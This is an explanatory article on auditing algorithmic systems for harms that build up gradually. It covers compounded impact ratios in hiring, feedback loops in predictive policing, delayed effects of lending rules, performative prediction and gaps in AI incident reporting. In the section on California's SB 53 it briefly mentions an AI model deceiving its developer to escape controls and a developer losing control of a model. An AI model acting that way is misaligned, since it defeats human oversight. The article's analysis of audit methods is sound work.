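# Auditing Algorithmic Systems for Harms That Build Up Gradually

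## What gradual harm is and why it is hard to see

Algorithmic systems are programs that sort, score, recommend or decide. They rank job applications, set insurance prices, pick the next video and flag benefit claims for review. An algorithmic audit systematically checks what such a system does, or how it affects people, against a stated standard. The standard may be a law, a company's own policy, or a limit the auditors set beforehand, such as an error rate for women no more than one percentage point above the rate for men.

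In an internal audit, the organisation that builds or runs the system examines it, often before release and with full access to code and data. In an external audit, researchers, journalists or campaigners examine the system from outside, usually with only the access the public has. In a legally required audit, a statute or regulation sets at least part of the method.

Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened more than 500 papers and found 62 audits of systems in public use, most of them about discrimination or about distortion, such as skewed search results. Bandy quotes an earlier definition by Raji and Buolamwini that limits an audit to the outcomes of a "fixed algorithm", which leaves out any system that changes while people are using it. Bandy also excluded nine papers because they studied how people experience or perceive a system rather than its output. Both limits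 make sense when auditing a system at a single point in time, but they are a poor fit for harm that takes months to appear and may appear only in the people affected. The definition above therefore includes a system's effects on people.

Gradual harm is harm that becomes visible or serious only when many small effects add up over time, across people or across decisions. An incident, by contrast, is a bounded event in which a system causes, or nearly causes, harm, and it can be reported as a single case. For example, if a shop's face recognition camera mistakes a customer for a known thief and staff turn her out, a report can give the date, the place and the victim.

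In *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (2025), the legal scholar Sylvia Lu lists three features that make algorithmic harms hard to regulate: they accumulate, they are everywhere, and they are intangible. Collecting someone's personal data once may reveal little about their life, but collecting it a hundred times may reveal a great deal. Lu also argues that the incidents reported so far are a small fraction of the harm, which is plausible but cannot be established from the incidents alone.

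Whether a harm is gradual depends on how it arrives, so the usual lists of what people lose don't show which harms are gradual. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) sorts the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks into five groups. Two of the groups are allocative harms, where someone misses out on a job or a loan, and quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some people than for others. Either kind can happen all at once or build up over time.

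### Four ways for harm to build up

Small losses can add up for one person. A video feed that keeps a viewer watching for ten extra minutes a day takes about 60 hours from her over a year, though she would not notice the loss on any one evening. Lu gives the similar example of social media, where no single day's use troubles anyone and the habit forms over weeks or months.

A harm can also be small for each person but large in total. Suppose a billing program overcharges each of two million electricity customers by 40 cents a month. Hardly anyone will spend an hour on the phone over 40 cents, and the company collects $800,000 a month that it is not owed. Reporting systems built for events handle this kind of harm badly because it is ongoing, with no clear start or end.

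Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in the system itself. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's mail misfiles a few more genuine messages each month as people change banks, jobs and writing habits, even though nobody has altered the filter.

The last way is through a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or conditions that shape its later outputs. For example, a supermarket program might order next week's bread based on this week's sales. One rainy week, sales dip and the program orders less. The next week, the usual customers return and some find the shelf empty. The sales record doesn't include the bread they would have bought, so the order stays low, and the next dip lowers it further. An auditor could find this problem hard to see because the program's forecasts match its own sales data.

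### The impact ratio and six small steps

Auditors who compare groups often start with the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women pass a screening test, the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

In 1978 four US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law against job discrimination, adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. The guidelines include a well-known rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Under it, the EEOC (2024) and its partners generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above four-fifths as no such evidence. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one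 may not if it rests on small numbers. Where the figures point to adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at the procedure over a longer period, which is about as close as the rule comes to addressing gradual harm. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI.

The impact ratio can be close to 1, which suggests near-equality, even when one group fails much more often than the other. If 98% of one group and 94% of another pass an automated identity check, the ratio is 0.96, but the second group fails three times as often (6% against 2%).

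Now take a hiring process with six successive stages and an impact ratio of 0.96 at each. Perhaps 50% of the favoured group pass each stage and 48% of the other group do. No stage comes anywhere near 0.8. But a candidate has to pass all six, so the ratios multiply:

0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.96⁶ ≈ 0.78

The figure is still 0.82 after five stages and falls below the threshold at the sixth. If 10,000 people from each group apply, about 156 from the favoured group and about 122 from the other pass all six stages.

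This example assumes that the same group loses at every stage, by the same proportion, and that nobody can skip a stage. It also assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that within each group, passing one tells you nothing about the chance of passing the next. If the six stages were copies of one test, whoever passed the first would pass the rest, and the ratio would stay at 0.96. Real processes probably lie between these two cases. The disadvantaged group can also do better than average at later stages, since a harsh early stage may leave only its strongest candidates. An auditor can avoid assuming independence by calculating each group's pass rate at each stage among only those who reached it. The ratios between the groups' pass rates then multiply to the true overall ratio. This requires records that follow people from stage to stage.

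The American guidelines deal with part of this. The EEOC looks first at the total selection process for a job, the "bottom line", and expects an employer to examine the separate components if the total shows adverse impact. Six stages inside one company, each with a ratio of 0.96, would combine to 0.78 and fall below the four-fifths threshold. But when the employer examined the stages separately, each would pass on its own. If the stages belong to different organisations (a college's admissions score, a job site's ranking, an employer's screening test), probably nobody calculates a total.

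The rule is losing its legal support. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects alone and so press employers towards decisions based on race. The Office also wants plaintiffs to prove that the particular practice they challenge caused the disparity, which is difficult when a gap is divided evenly among six stages. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* withdrew that department's own copy of the guidelines from October 26, 2026. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent its proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gave January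 2027 as the planned effective date. Liability for disparate impact would remain in the statute, where private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use it. Auditors will probably keep using 0.8 as a convention even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

### Exposure, baseline and comparison

A finding of gradual harm needs a rate, a baseline and a comparison with what would have happened without the system. If a benefits office's software wrongly refuses 300 claims in March, an auditor cannot tell from that number alone whether the harm is gradual.

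Calculating the rate requires a measure of exposure, which is how often people encounter the system in a way that could harm them. If the software wrongly refused 300 claims in March, that is 3% of 10,000 decisions but 0.3% of 100,000. Exposure is often the hardest number for outsiders to get, because the operator holds it. In American hiring, it may become even harder to get. National Law Review describes a separate proposal, at an earlier stage than the main withdrawal, to end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity.

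A baseline is the level of an outcome against which an auditor judges a change or a gap. If the office wrongly refused 2% of claims a year earlier, 3% now is a rise. The choice of baseline can determine whether the auditor notices a rise. If the error rate starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points each month, it will reach 3.2% after a year, but an auditor who compares each month only with the one before will see twelve small changes that each look like noise.

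Even if a rise is real, the system may not have caused it. Suppose new rules made claims harder to judge that year, and wrongful refusals rose from 2% to 3.5% in a neighbouring office where clerks still decide by hand. Compared with that office, the software's 3% looks like an improvement. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the system, so auditors have to compare it with a similar office, an earlier period or, best of all, a group excluded from the system at random.

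A comparison is needed because harm is itself a comparative idea. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) found in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that most articles on algorithmic harm never define "harm". Those that do tend to follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a harm sets back a person's interests and leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Lu defines harm in much the same way.

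The account has known flaws. If one harm prevents a greater one, the victim ends up no worse off than she would have been, so the comparison shows no harm. A similar problem arises at the benefits office. Software that wrongly refuses 3% of claims does well against clerks who would have wrongly refused 3.5%, but it may refuse some people the clerks would have approved. Diberardino and colleagues also insist on separating harms from wrongs, since a justified layoff can harm an employee without wronging her. An audit can show that people are worse off, but the rates it measures can't establish whether anyone treated them unjustly.

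A single case rarely provides any of this information. A woman whose application fails does not know how many others applied, how often people like her failed last year, or how she would have done under another procedure. Even her complete file might not help. At the first stage of the hiring example, 52 of every 100 candidates in the disadvantaged group fail, whereas 50 would fail at the favoured group's rate. The gap therefore accounts for two of the 52 failures, but the files do not show which two. Over all six stages, it accounts for about 34 of the group's 9,878 rejections, or one in 290.

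An investigator can sometimes get a comparison from a single case by running the same application through the system again with only the name changed. She still wouldn't know how often the name affects the outcome.

Small gaps are also hard to detect without a lot of data. An auditor needs roughly 9,800 people in each group to tell a pass rate of 48% from one of 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the gap. Many employers will not see that many applicants in a decade. Auditors also cannot count on the people affected to report harm. Lu points out that victims often do not know a harm exists and that trade secrecy keeps outsiders from investigating. Diberardino and colleagues note that people also adapt to their circumstances and may not feel set back even where any reasonable observer would say they had been.

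Some kinds of evidence fill these gaps better than others. Mathematical models show how fast small effects can grow under given assumptions, but they contain no data on real people. Incident reports and complaints describe individual cases and usually don't record exposure to the system, though pooled complaints can reveal a pattern. Records of decisions provide the denominators for calculating rates and let auditors compare groups. Continuous monitoring compares a system in use with its own baseline, and outsiders can attempt the same through repeated tests without the operator's help. Studies that follow users for weeks or months can come closest to showing how people would fare without the system, at least when researchers randomly assign who uses it. Legally required audits can reveal figures that operators would otherwise withhold, if the law specifies the right ones.

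## Mathematical models of how small effects grow

A feedback loop like the one in the supermarket's bread orders can pass a test on any single day. Researchers study such loops by modeling a system's rules and simulating thousands of days. The results can show an auditor which harms a one-time test will miss and which numbers someone must record to catch them.

Researchers have modeled two settings in particular detail: lending and predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where officers patrol.

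### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial policing program, on drug crime records from Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, although estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Using those records, the algorithm would have targeted black residents for patrols at roughly twice the rate of white residents. To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added the extra crimes to its data. The predicted gap between targeted and untargeted places grew over the simulated year.

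*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens, using an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each morning someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. Crime in the other area that day adds no ball.

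Suppose the two areas have exactly the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first four days might go like this:

| Day | Area visited | Crime found | Red balls (A) | Black balls (B) | Chance of visiting A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | yes | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | no | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | A | yes | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | A | yes | 4 | 1 | 80% |

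An early imbalance like this is common. The first three recorded crimes all come from the same area half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the officer chose an area each morning by tossing a fair coin. Nothing in the model then corrects the imbalance. With four red balls and one black, the officer spends 80% of days in A, so about 80% of new records come from A, which appears to confirm the 80%. Each new ball also shifts the proportions less than the one before, so the split gradually settles.

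If crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols going to A is a random draw from a beta distribution, which describes the probabilities of values between 0 and 1. Its shape here depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, the share will usually end up between 50% and 70%. Records that start lopsided therefore tend to stay lopsided, however many new crimes the department logs.

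If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%, even though B has only about 52% of the crime.

That result describes the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. Starting from 100 records in each area, and ignoring chance, B's share reaches 60% only after about 14,000 records and 90% only after more than three trillion. It grows much faster when old records are deleted. If each new record replaces a random old one, so that the urn always holds 200, B reaches 90% after about 4,700 new records. Real systems do drop old data (Ensign and colleagues trained their simulated PredPol on the previous 180 days), so an auditor should ask how far back the training records go.

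Police also learn about crime from residents' reports. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it, even if residents report crime at its true rate. They compared the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the top area should get 56.7% of the patrols split between the two. When the simulated urn was updated only with crimes that officers discovered, all patrols eventually went there. With discoveries and residents' reports weighted equally, their formula gives about 60%, a small error. But this assumes that reporting is unbiased, and they cite considerable evidence that it isn't.

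Their correction adds a second draw. When the officer finds a crime, someone draws another ball, and the new record goes into the urn only if that ball is of the other colour. Say 90% of patrols go to A and the two areas have equal crime. Of every 100 crimes found, 90 are in A, and 10% of those, or nine, go into the urn. The other ten are in B, and 90% of those, also nine, go in. The added records now match the true crime rates. In 300 simulated year-long runs, applying the same filter to PredPol's input data brought its predictions close to the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

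The correction needs a measure of exposure, in this case how often officers went to each area, but crime records don't contain this information. Hiring records have the same gap because an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hired. If many employers use one vendor's algorithm, their records may all be missing the same people.

### Tests on real patrols and real records

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides evidence on whether the loop occurs outside simulations. It analyses a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day officers received a map with 20 small target boxes, without knowing whether an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes were about twice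 as high on algorithm days but, as far as the data show, this was because the algorithm picked places with more crime.

This is good evidence against an immediate effect on who gets arrested, but weak evidence against a gradual one. The trial switched between algorithm and analyst from day to day within the same division, so crimes recorded on algorithm days could later feed into both the algorithm's and the analyst's maps. A bias that built up over months would probably have affected both and cancelled out in the comparison. The analysts' work may also have had its own feedback loops. Brantingham and colleagues point out that the algorithm used burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report themselves, and they are less optimistic about systems trained on arrests. Lum had already argued in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, that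 victims' reports don't solve the problem, because willingness to call the police also varies between neighbourhoods.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) replayed real crime records from Baltimore over 300 simulated days to compare PredPol's method with hot spots policing, an older practice that sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. The patrols were simulated, and each officer in a neighbourhood was assumed to have a 50% chance of detecting a given crime. In half of the eight scenarios, residents reported 40% of crimes.

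Both methods concentrated patrols over time, so the older practice also has a feedback loop. PredPol had the smallest average gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods in five of the eight scenarios, and detected the largest share of crime in seven. Semsar and colleagues nonetheless concluded that PredPol's bias grew faster than that of hot spots policing, which could make it worse over a longer period. The results depended on the measure and the length of the records. In five scenarios, the racial gap in police share grew fastest under hot spots policing based on only one month of data, which is consistent with the urn calculations for short memories.

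In some Baltimore scenarios the feedback loop sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. An auditor who checks only the groups expected to be harmed could miss a loop that harms a different group.

### Loans that change the borrower

In the urn model, crime stays constant while the records change. A loan can also change the borrower, by raising or lowering their credit score. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts feedback loops into five types, based on a review of 27 papers, and treats effects on people's own characteristics as a separate type.

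Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending and its effect on a group's mean credit score. The score distribution π(x) is the share of the group with score x. The selection rule τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score. The last ingredient, Δ(x), is the expected change in a borrower's score. The change in the group's mean is then the sum over all scores:

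Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

In the experiments, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, while the score of anyone refused a loan doesn't change. A loan therefore raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a higher chance of repayment, 80%, to break even.

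Take a disadvantaged group A made up as follows:

| Share of group A | Chance of repaying | Expected score change per loan |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 |
| 30% | 70% | +7.5 |
| 50% | 50% | −37.5 |

In group B, 90% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. A bank that seeks only to maximise profit lends to 20% of A and 90% of B. The impact ratio is 0.22, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, yet A's mean score rises by 10.5 points (20% of 52.5).

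Suppose the bank must approve both groups at the same rate, a rule known as demographic parity, so the impact ratio is exactly 1. The bank will choose the most profitable common rate, which depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If A makes up 40% of applicants, the bank approves half of each group, and A's mean rises by 12.75 points, more than before. If A makes up only 10%, the bank loses less by making bad loans to a few people in A than by turning away good customers in B, so it approves 90% of both groups, and A's mean falls by 2.25 points. At an approval rate of 84%, the gains and losses cancel and A's mean does not change.

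A rule that looks fair on the day of the audit can improve a group's position, leave it unchanged or worsen it. Liu and colleagues describe this with an "outcome curve", which plots the change in a group's mean against its approval rate. The curve rises while the next borrower in line is likely enough to repay, then falls and eventually drops below zero. A profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's mean as long as its standard is stricter than the borrower's break-even point. Requiring equal approval rates lowers the disadvantaged group's mean when that group is small and the other group's approval rate is high enough. Equal opportunity, which gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in both groups, can lead to any of the three outcomes. In some cases it gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than the profit-maximising bank would.

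They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Requiring equal approval rates lowered the black group's mean score when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. The profit-maximising and equal opportunity rules did not lower the mean in either case.

These results do not show that profit maximisation is fair. In the worked example, it raises B's mean by 47.25 points, so the gap between the groups widens by almost 37 points even though A also improves. The model treats refused applicants as unharmed, so any harm from refusal appears only in the gap. If banks underestimate how well a disadvantaged group repays, they lend it too little to begin with, and rules that raise its approval rate help in more situations.

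To tell whether a lending rule is raising or lowering people's credit scores, an auditor needs repayment rates at each score and the later scores of the people the bank assessed, because approval rates alone don't show this.

### More rounds, and predictions that come true

*Fairness Is Not Static*, by D'Amour and colleagues, uses simulations to extend the lending model from one round to many, so it can show how effects build on each other. Srinivasan (2020) reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that under equal opportunity the disadvantaged group's credit scores fell further behind than under profit maximisation, but the group also received significantly more loans. Whether the group was worse off under equal opportunity depends on whether the auditor measures credit scores or loans.

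The simulations also showed that the bank could treat the groups equally at every step but unequally overall. Suppose that in both groups it approves 50% of the applicants who would repay in a lean year's pool and 90% in a good year's. Group 1 has 100 such applicants in the lean year and 300 in the good year, while group 2 has 300 and then 100. Over both years, the bank approves 80% of the applicants who would repay in group 1 and 60% in group 2, although an audit of either year alone would find equal rates. An auditor should therefore test the pooled years as well as each year, and then find out why the groups applied at different times.

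The set of applicants can also shrink. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate borrowers who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals, or after seeing how their peers fare. If the people a bank treats worst stop applying, its approval rate among those who remain may rise, so an auditor also needs to count the people who leave.

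*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that rates a customer as risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Standard machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution, but in this framework the distribution depends on the model in use, so each retrained model learns from data that the previous model helped to produce.

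A version of their simplest example shows how this affects an audit. In it, 60% of one group of borrowers would default if the bank charged everyone the same interest rate. The bank instead sets rates by predicted risk, and every 10 percentage points of predicted risk above 50% add 3 points to the actual default rate. The first model, trained on old data, predicts that 60% will default, and 63% do. After retraining, the model predicts 63%, and 63.9% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at about 64.3%.

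Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it influences would produce the same model again. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model shifts the data only a little. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

At the stable point, an auditor who checks the model's accuracy will find nothing wrong, although the bank's use of the model has raised the default rate by more than four points. To see the harm, the auditor needs a baseline from outside the feedback loop, here the original 60%. Optimising for accuracy can increase the harm. Once the model's own influence is counted, the model with the smallest squared error predicts 75% and raises the default rate to 67.5%, because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability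 is further from 50%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always achievable, however strongly predictions affect events, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

Falling accuracy can also be harmless. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of job training, which raises people's chances of finding work. If an employment office offers training to people its model expects to stay unemployed, and the training works, the model's predictions turn out wrong. A monitoring system might record the programme's success as drift.

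### How much depends on the assumptions

The main objection to all these models is that their results follow from dynamics that the researchers assumed and hardly anyone has measured. In the lending example, with equal approval rates of 90%, group A's mean fell by 2.25 points, but it rises by 0.85 if a default lowers a borrower's score by 140 points instead of 150. The penalty of 150 was a modelling choice, as were the 20% extra crime in Oakland and the 50% detection rate in Baltimore. Perdomo and colleagues likewise started from real data but modelled how people respond. Their framework also assumes that a given model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. This excludes the urn, where history matters, and probably many gradual harms.

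Some conclusions from these models depend on far fewer assumptions than others. Ensign and colleagues assumed, in the police's favour, that officers discover crime at its true rate and stop people without prejudice. A feedback loop still appears, because data is collected only where the officers go. Lum makes a similar point in the HRDAG replies. Even if a department started with representative data, applying the algorithm would make the data unrepresentative, whether or not the Oakland drug-use estimates were right. These arguments are enough to justify checking patrol logs, but they don't establish how large the bias in a particular city will be.

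The lending results are more fragile, since even the direction of the effect depends on the assumed numbers. An auditor can vary the assumptions to see which ones change the result. *FairSense* (2025) does this systematically, using many simulated runs to estimate how design choices and outside conditions affect long-term fairness in cases that include predictive policing. If the result reverses within the plausible range, as it does between penalties of 140 and 150 points, the auditor can't settle the question with the model and has to measure the penalty.

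*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) uses that approach to train a new model under limits on delayed impacts. The training data record how an earlier model's prediction later affected each person. A bank using this method would track the credit scores of approved and refused applicants for a year or two. Approving a few borderline applicants at random would also help, because the bank otherwise never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

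## What incident reports record and what they miss

Auditors can use models to show how a harm might grow, but they also need evidence of harm that has already happened, and incident reports are an obvious source. Aviation authorities have long published records of crashes and near misses so that the industry can learn from them, and several organisations now keep similar records for AI. Some laws require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities.

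A gradual harm appears in these records only if someone notices and reports it, and if it meets the record keepers' definition of an incident.

### Five definitions of an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident. Volunteers build the AI Incident Database by submitting published reports, mostly news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers cases from the news. AIAAIC is a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Two laws, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, require some companies to report incidents.

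| Definition | What counts | Could a gradual harm qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI | Only if someone can point to an event |
| OECD | An "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to a listed harm | Yes, on the wording |
| AIAAIC | A "sudden" event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | No, on the wording |
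| EU AI Act | An "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to death, other serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights law | Mainly as a breach of rights |
| SB 53 | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage involving the most powerful models, or certain deception by a model | Almost never |

The AI Incident Database accepts harms of any severity, but only if someone can tie them to an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about face recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The database's editors held them back because nobody had yet documented a misidentification.

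To address this, the database added two categories. An "issue" is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. A "variant" is an incident that involves the same system and causes as one already on record and leads to similar harms. Grouping variants saves editors from writing up every repeat. These categories help with harms that recur visibly, such as a thousand misidentifications at one checkpoint, but someone still has to spot each variant. In the six-stage hiring example, nobody could have filed the extra failures in the disadvantaged group because nobody could tell which failures were the extra ones.

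The OECD's wording is the broadest. It covers a "circumstance", which needs no start date, and the listed harms include human rights violations and harm to communities. A benefits system that wrongly refuses a few more claims each month could qualify, but the monitor would include it only if journalists had written about it.

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents. These systems include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, where gradual harm is likely, but most of the Act's thresholds are high: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. A gradual harm is most likely to qualify under the remaining category, an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, because an employer can break discrimination law without any dramatic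 event. However, someone must first establish the infringement, and detecting a small gap between groups means comparing thousands of decisions. The definition of a serious incident doesn't require that comparison, although the Act has separate duties to monitor systems after release.

Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 to report a death and 15 to report most other cases. These deadlines suit an event that somebody discovers on a particular day. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), the duty also covers "widespread infringements", roughly unlawful acts that harm people's collective interests in several member states. This category comes closer to covering gradual harm, but someone still has to show that the conduct is unlawful.

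*Article 113* of the Act, which the EU amended in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies the Act generally from August 2, 2026, and the reporting duty is not among the exceptions. But the article postpones until at least December 2, 2027 the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. Since only providers of high-risk systems have to report, the duty probably has little practical force before then.

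SB 53 is much narrower, covering only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). Developers of these models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

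Such incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or after a developer loses control of a model. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

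If such a model ran the billing program that overcharges customers by a total of $800,000 a month, the losses would take 104 years to reach $1 billion. The definition would exclude them anyway, because they don't come from a "single incident". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended a reporting system to learn what harms arise in practice as people adopt these models. The legislature cited the group's work but required reports only for catastrophes and a few related cases. New York has adopted California's definition.

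None of this settles when an incident begins and ends, or how to count one failure that affects many people, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Whether anyone reports a gradual harm can depend on the answer. The overcharging could be counted as two million incidents, each too small to report, or as one large incident.

### How news coverage shapes the databases

A harm that fits a definition may still never reach a database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters it must pass. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition.

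The probabilities of passing these filters multiply. If a type of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter, 53% of cases reach the database. If it has a 50% chance at each, fewer than 2% do. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is likely to get through, because regulators investigate it and newspapers cover it. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

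By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor held 9,218, as well as 5,312 "hazards", cases that could plausibly lead to an incident. These counts aren't comparable. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors supplied 84% of all submissions, so its contents partly reflect what those people read. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories, and groups articles about an event only if they appear within four days. If reporters return to a case months later, the monitor may count it again.

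This selection can distort what researchers conclude about who suffers harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. In most of them, the victims had not used the AI system, and many cases involved deliberate misuse such as deepfakes. But Li and colleagues warn that harms with no single triggering event, such as psychological addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, are unlikely to appear in either database. These harms would fall largely on users, so a fuller record might show users making up a larger share of victims.

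A gradual harm can also enter the record when it ends in an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents involving children, including the death by suicide of a 14-year-old who had talked to a chatbot character for months. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. Another teenager who became isolated over a similar period and then stopped using the app would probably not appear in an incident database.

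Press reports also tend to leave out technical causes. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept this criticism after studying 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, but argue that the database is more useful for showing how companies, victims and lawmakers react to failures. However, only 5.8% of new incidents have had a formal public response from a developer or operator since the editors began recording these responses in 2023.

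### Compulsory reports on medical devices

A legal duty to report makes the record less dependent on the press, but it doesn't remove the other problems. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 823 AI devices and 943 related reports from 2010 to 2023.

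They found that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure looks too high, since the four largest product types in their own breakdown account for 776 reports, or 82%. The reports are heavily concentrated either way, with 319 for a system that identifies microbes in patient samples and 275 for a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

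These two products are not necessarily the least safe. Their makers may report problems more diligently, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people use each device. Many of the reports about the glucose monitor described user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A platform for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

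All 943 reports also lacked the event's location, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, the figures were about 90%, 22% and 13%. Missing dates and locations especially hinder a search for gradual harm, because nobody can plot a rise without dates, and without locations it is hard to see that a device performs worse in some places than in others.

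Even complete reports would miss a slow loss of accuracy. Manufacturers have to report a malfunction only when it would probably kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The device may be working correctly, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of health. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no single patient's report would show the error.

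Drift is also hard to report, because you can't see it in a single error. Suppose a program that reads scans finds 95 of every 100 tumours when it goes on sale, but only 90 three years later because patients and scanners have changed. Doctors will see some missed tumours, as the manufacturer told them to expect. Five of every ten misses are now due to drift, but doctors can't tell them from the rest. A doctor who loses faith in the program may stop using it without telling anyone.

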